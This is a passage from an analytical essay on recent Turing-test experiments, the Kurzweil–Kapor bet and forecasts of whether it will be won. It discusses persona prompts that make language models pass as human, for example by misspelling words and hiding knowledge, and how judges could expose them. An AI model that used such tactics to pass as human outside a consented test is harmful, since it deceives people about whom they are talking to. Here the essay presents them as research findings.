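Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some programming or instruction. Without a prompt, a model would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into the model, making the prompt unnecessary. This is a good defence of the claim that a machine passed, since the prompt was fixed in advance and nobody helped the model during the conversation. But the models without a persona were also told that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, and they still did much worse. Bergen likewise says in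 UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

GPT-5.2 seems to have been better at working it out. Segersven and Henttonen gave it the same description of the experiment as the human participants and asked it to write its own prompt. They used that prompt in every game, adding only the instruction about length. A model can therefore write a prompt good enough for this kind of test, though the small number of judges limits this finding as well.

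### ELIZA's score

In the three-party test, judges took ELIZA, a program about sixty years old, for the human in 23 per cent of its games, and GPT-4o in 21 per cent. This result raises doubts about the test. Many judges may have been careless. If attentive judges always recognised ELIZA and the others guessed, nearly half of the verdicts in its games would have been guesses.

Jones and Bergen accept that some judges may have been gullible or inattentive, but they also found in the transcripts that many judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was nothing like the AI they knew. One judge doubted that an AI would be so rude. GPT-4o without a persona probably did poorly because it behaved as people expect a chatbot to.

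Guessing also cannot explain the high scores. It pulls a machine's pass rate towards 50 per cent, which raises a weak machine's score and lowers a strong one's. If some judges in GPT-4.5's games were guessing, the others must have chosen it as the human more than 73 per cent of the time. A better argument against treating the pass rate as a measure of intelligence is that GPT-4o scored no higher than ELIZA, despite being far more capable.

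### Whether passing shows intelligence

Bernardo Gonçalves, a researcher at the University of São Paulo and the University of Cambridge, argues without relying on pass rates that machines have passed the test. In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) reads Turing's game as a thought experiment and sees little point in staging it with human participants. On this reading, Turing wanted a machine that learned from experience. In 1951 Turing said that a machine built to do well on any given range of tests would not be adequate proof, and that arranging its education to produce an intended result would be a gross form of cheating. Gonçalves holds that language models meet Turing's requirement because their abilities grow through training and ordinary people can find them human-like in conversation.

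Kurzweil is right that nobody programmed the models' replies one by one, but the persona prompt is harder to fit into his account. Turing hoped that a learning machine would pick up human fallibility without special coaching, but the 2024 prompt told GPT-4 to misspell words and be bad at maths. The model had learned how to write like a careless young person, but Jones and Bergen had to tell it that doing so would help.

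The philosopher John Searle made the best-known objection to any such test. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook to answer Chinese messages. The answers could convince a Chinese speaker outside, yet the person in the room would understand none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the replies are.

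Gonçalves answers a simpler version of this worry, that the models only repeat what they have stored. A machine that worked from memory alone would need a stored answer for every possible course of the conversation, and the number of possible courses grows exponentially with the conversation's length. By one estimate he cites, a memory the size of the known universe would hold enough answers for less than a minute of conversation. So the models must be doing something more general than looking up replies. But this does not refute Searle, because his rulebook could be as general as one likes.

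In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) argues that we call other people intelligent because of what they say and do, without looking at how their neurons fire, and that a judge has to treat a machine the same way. He thinks the verdict depends partly on the judge, since an ordinary person having a friendly chat will readily accept a language model as intelligent, while an expert who probes it for weaknesses will not. He therefore rejects the question of whether a model has passed "the" Turing test and asks instead whether any system consistently passes many such tests with many judges.

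Jones and Bergen make a more limited claim, that the test measures how human a machine seems. They deny that the models won through stylistic tricks alone, because a machine must seem more human than half of the real people it faces. This argument is only partly convincing. If judges decide mainly on style, as many of theirs did, a machine can beat real people on style. The Finnish judges who relied on language were misled in this way. The models did have to follow the conversation and give sensible answers, which takes considerable ability, but few judges asked questions that tested the common sense Kurzweil expects a valid Turing test to require.

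## Whether those results would win the bet

No experiment so far could have won the bet for Kurzweil, because only a session held under its own rules counts. The experiments can still help to predict how such a session would go. Jones and Bergen's two-party test of 2024 and three-party test of 2025 compare with the bet as follows:

| | Two-party test | Three-party test | The bet |
|---|---|---|---|
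| Conversation | Up to 5 minutes with one partner | Up to 5 minutes, shared between two partners | 2 hours with each of four candidates |
| Judges | About 100 per system, from Prolific | 126 students and 158 people from Prolific | Three per trial, appointed by the committee |
| Human foils beside the machine | None | One | Three |
| Verdict | Human or machine | Which partner is the human | Human or machine, for each candidate |
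| Ranking | None | None | All four, from least to most human |
| Who chooses the system | The researchers | The researchers | Whoever calls the session |

The bet's longer interviews make its test harder to pass. Even in the 15-minute experiment that Jones and Bergen added later, a judge had about seven and a half minutes with each partner, a sixteenth of the time the bet allows. The committee can also appoint judges who know how language models fail.

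Other differences may help the machine. In a three-party test, a judge who becomes certain that one partner is human knows that the other is the machine. In the bet, identifying one human still leaves three candidates. Kurzweil could also try many models and prompts in private, then call a session himself and enter the best one. And the judges may not know the foils, which would leave them with less in common to ask about. Jones and Bergen suggest that their students were harder to fool than the Prolific participants because they could ask about campus slang and lunch spots.

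### What the pass rates imply

The bet's first condition requires at least two of the three judges to call the machine human. If each judge does so independently with probability p, the chance that exactly two do is 3p²(1 − p) and the chance that all three do is p³, for a total of 3p² − 2p³. GPT-4's 54 per cent in the two-party test gives a chance of about 56 per cent, and GPT-4.5's 73 per cent in the three-party test gives about 82 per cent. But judges who question the same machine may well react alike, and if all three always agreed, the chance would be p.

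Neither score applies directly to the bet. GPT-4.5's comes from a forced choice, in which a judge had to reject one partner to accept the other, whereas a judge in the bet can call both human or both machines. GPT-4's comes from separate verdicts like the bet's, but a different group of judges in the same study mistook a third of the real humans for machines. Both scores come from five-minute chats, and neither test included the bet's ranking condition.

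Even a machine no different from the foils could fail that condition. If the four candidates are ordered by median rank, with ties broken at random, such a machine is equally likely to land in each place. In the top two places, it has at least two foils level with it or below it, so it meets the condition at least half the time. In the bottom two, it can meet the condition only if it ties with a foil placed above it. Ties raise its overall chance to 56 per cent if the judges rank independently and at random, but if they all agree on the order, there are no ties and the chance is exactly half.

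Forced-choice scores are more useful here because a ranking compares candidates with each other. GPT-5 beat the human foil in 59 per cent of the 15-minute games. If it had an independent 59 per cent chance of beating each of three foils, a judge would rank it in the top two about 63 per cent of the time, and at least two of three judges would do so about 70 per cent of the time. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because a machine that performs badly in an interview is likely to lose to all three foils at once. Still, if two-hour interviews and better judges made no difference, GPT-5 would be more likely than not to meet the ranking condition in a single trial.

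GPT-4.5's higher score is less secure because it depends on judges noticing a difference between the model and a person but misreading it. A judge who learned to distrust whatever had led others to pick GPT-4.5 could, in principle, reverse those verdicts and choose it only 27 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 would then have about an 18 per cent chance of convincing at least two of three such judges.

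### What two hours might expose

A machine that usually passes a 15-minute test could still usually fail a two-hour one. In the 15-minute games, the median judge exchanged 44 messages with the two partners together. At that pace, a judge talking to one candidate for two hours would exchange about 350, half of them replies. If each reply had a 1 per cent chance of giving the machine away, it would go undetected through the 11 replies of a typical 15-minute conversation about 90 per cent of the time, but through 175 replies only about 17 per cent of the time.

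It is unclear whether machines give themselves away at a steady rate. Jones and Bergen found that judges in the five-minute games identified LLaMa more accurately when the games lasted longer, but the number of messages made no difference in the 15-minute games. In the Finnish games, Segersven and Henttonen found that 37 per cent of the opinions judges gave after each question were right, 39 per cent were wrong and 24 per cent were undecided. Only 8 per cent of the final verdicts were undecided, but right and wrong answers were still almost equal.

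In the untimed games of *A Rigorous Turing Test*, judges took about 14 minutes on average to reach a verdict on GPT-4-Turbo. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits may explain other researchers' positive results, but they found no significant effect of length on accuracy in their own games. Judges were wrong in only one of the 37 games against the machine, so there was almost no variation in accuracy to analyze. The researchers also prompted the model to answer in formal language, which many judges associate with chatbots.

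More text can even make the task harder. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real online group discussions from generated ones. They did best with threads of eight posts and were close to chance with threads of 16, possibly because they lost concentration. But they could only read the threads, while a judge in the bet can ask follow-up questions about anything suspicious.

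A judge with two hours could ask about an invented life in many different ways. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tested models with a game like Twenty Questions, in which the model secretly chooses something and answers yes or no. Most models changed their secret choice at least once in every dialogue, and the rate ranged from about 17 per cent of turns to more than 50 per cent. An invented childhood has the same weakness, since the model may not have settled details it hasn't yet written down. Whoever enters the machine can reduce the problem by putting a long biography in the prompt. Human foils who invent a past may also contradict themselves.

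Limited memory is a smaller problem than it was when Kurzweil wrote his book. Two people taking turns at 40 words a minute would type fewer than 5,000 words in two hours, and current models can take in many times that at once. Using all of that text well is harder. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models moved away from their assigned role as the conversation grew, in one case within eight rounds. This likely happens because the original instructions influence the model less as other text accumulates. One of the reviewed studies found that models eventually went back to their default behaviour, which for a commercial chatbot means sounding like an assistant.

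The subject of the conversation also matters. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers measured models' internal activity during simulated conversations. The models stayed close to their assistant persona when the simulated users wanted help with code or writing, and moved furthest from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. These models were not pretending to be human, but if the pattern holds for models that are, Kapor's questions about feelings would be a poor way to bring out the assistant persona, and a request to fix a spreadsheet formula might work better.

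Typing rhythm could reveal a machine, but judges have misread it. One judge in the 2024 study was certain that GPT-4 was human because it took a while, supposedly to look up Addis Ababa. Another was certain that a real person was an AI, partly because the replies were slow. Jones and Bergen's software based its delays on the lengths of the messages, so a hard question did not produce a longer pause than an easy one of the same length. A careful judge might notice this over hundreds of replies. But the entrant could write better software, and the committee, which specifies the equipment under the rules published by KurzweilAI, could hide the timing altogether.

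Excessive knowledge is harder to disguise. One of the most reliable reasons judges gave in the three-party test was that a partner did not know something any AI should know. Over two hours a judge could ask about tax, football, chemistry and old pop songs, and the machine would have to feign ignorance of whatever a person of its invented age and job would not know. Claiming ignorance of everything, as Eugene Goostman did, would look just as suspicious.

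### Judges who know the machines

The best evidence that experience helps comes from a study of written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people read 300 articles and say whether a human or an AI wrote each one. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. They had no special training, and they succeeded even when the AI-written articles had been paraphrased or rewritten to hide their origin.

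This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's later experiments, in which people who often used chatbots were no better at spotting them. But an article contains far more connected prose than four short replies in slang, which have few of the words and sentence patterns that experienced readers look for. A judge in the bet could get connected prose by asking every candidate, including the human foils, to write several paragraphs defending an opinion, and then compare their answers. The committee needs only three judges, so it could choose people who have already proved good at spotting AI writing in trials.

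Motivation may matter too. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, compared a simple test with a stricter one. In the simple test, participants chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the stricter test, they took a short quiz on the instructions and then had five minutes with a human and a machine together. Both the judge and the human they were judging earned a bonus if the judge was right. An off-the-shelf model passed the simple test and failed the stricter one. The researchers changed several things at once, so the bonus may not have been the cause. Even so, the difference suggests that a pass in one format may not carry over to another.

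### Whether stronger models help

Language models have become far more capable since these experiments, but a machine wins the bet by imitating a person convincingly. Without a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group of judges. The newer GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.5 with the same persona prompt, although its games were longer. Greater ability should help a machine remember its story and plan its answers, but it also gives the machine more knowledge that it has to hide to pass as human.

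Most developers train their chatbots to be helpful assistants and to admit that they are AI. Temtsin and colleagues had to screen commercial systems by asking each one whether it was a bot and rejecting any that said yes. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a forecasting market on a high-quality Turing test, argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as well as the bet requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules.

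In *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, Jones told Neuroscience News that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans", at least in conversations of up to 15 minutes. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training for a closely related skill, in which models are rewarded for staying consistent with a human character throughout a dialogue. To win the bet, Kurzweil needs only one system, built for one session, and it doesn't have to be a commercial product. But someone has to want to build it, and a $20,000 charitable bet offers little reason to.

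### The forecasts

The 525 forecasters on Metaculus's question about the bet put the chance of an AI completing its Turing test before 2030 at 85 per cent in November 2025. The estimate had been about 88 per cent when Manifold opened *AGI When?*, so the later experiments did not make the forecasters more confident.

Traders on Manifold, who use play money, have been more doubtful. In July 2025 they gave Kurzweil a 60 per cent chance in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which resolves only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner. In June 2026 the 985 traders in a larger market, run by Daniel Reeves, put the chance that an AI will pass the bet's version of the test by the end of 2029 at 54 per cent.

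The difference is partly due to timing, since the newest Manifold figure is seven months later than the newest Metaculus figure. The two sites also attract different people, and Manifold traders have little reason to tie up play money for years to correct a price. The markets' wording matters if one side concedes. If Kapor conceded, Long Now could announce that Kurzweil had won, which would settle the first Manifold market in Kurzweil's favour even though no machine had completed the test. One trader thought a concession was the most likely way for any of these markets to resolve, because no test seemed to be planned. Another replied that Long Now appeared committed to holding one in 2029.

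Metaculus has a separate question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The machine must talk with the judges for at least two hours. The judges and foils must all be experts on how current AI systems fail, and they must try their best to expose the machine. It passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the foils. Any credible published test can settle the question, so it does not depend on Long Now or the two bettors.

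This test has stricter requirements for the participants than the bet but a lower pass mark. With three judges and three foils, a machine no different from the foils would pass about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the bet's ranking condition. Even so, in October 2025 forecasters' median date for a pass was 10 May 2029, with a quarter of the probability before 9 November 2026 and a quarter after October 2033. If the probability between the median and October 2033 is spread evenly, the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 is about 54 per cent.

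So forecasters on the same site were much less confident about a test with expert judges than about the bet, which allows expert judges but does not require them. The 85 per cent also looks too high because a perfect imitator would have only a 59 per cent chance of winning at least two of three trials if the judges ranked independently. To reach 85 per cent, one has to assume that a single successful trial is enough, that Kurzweil gets several sessions, that the machine seems more human than the foils, or that Kapor concedes.
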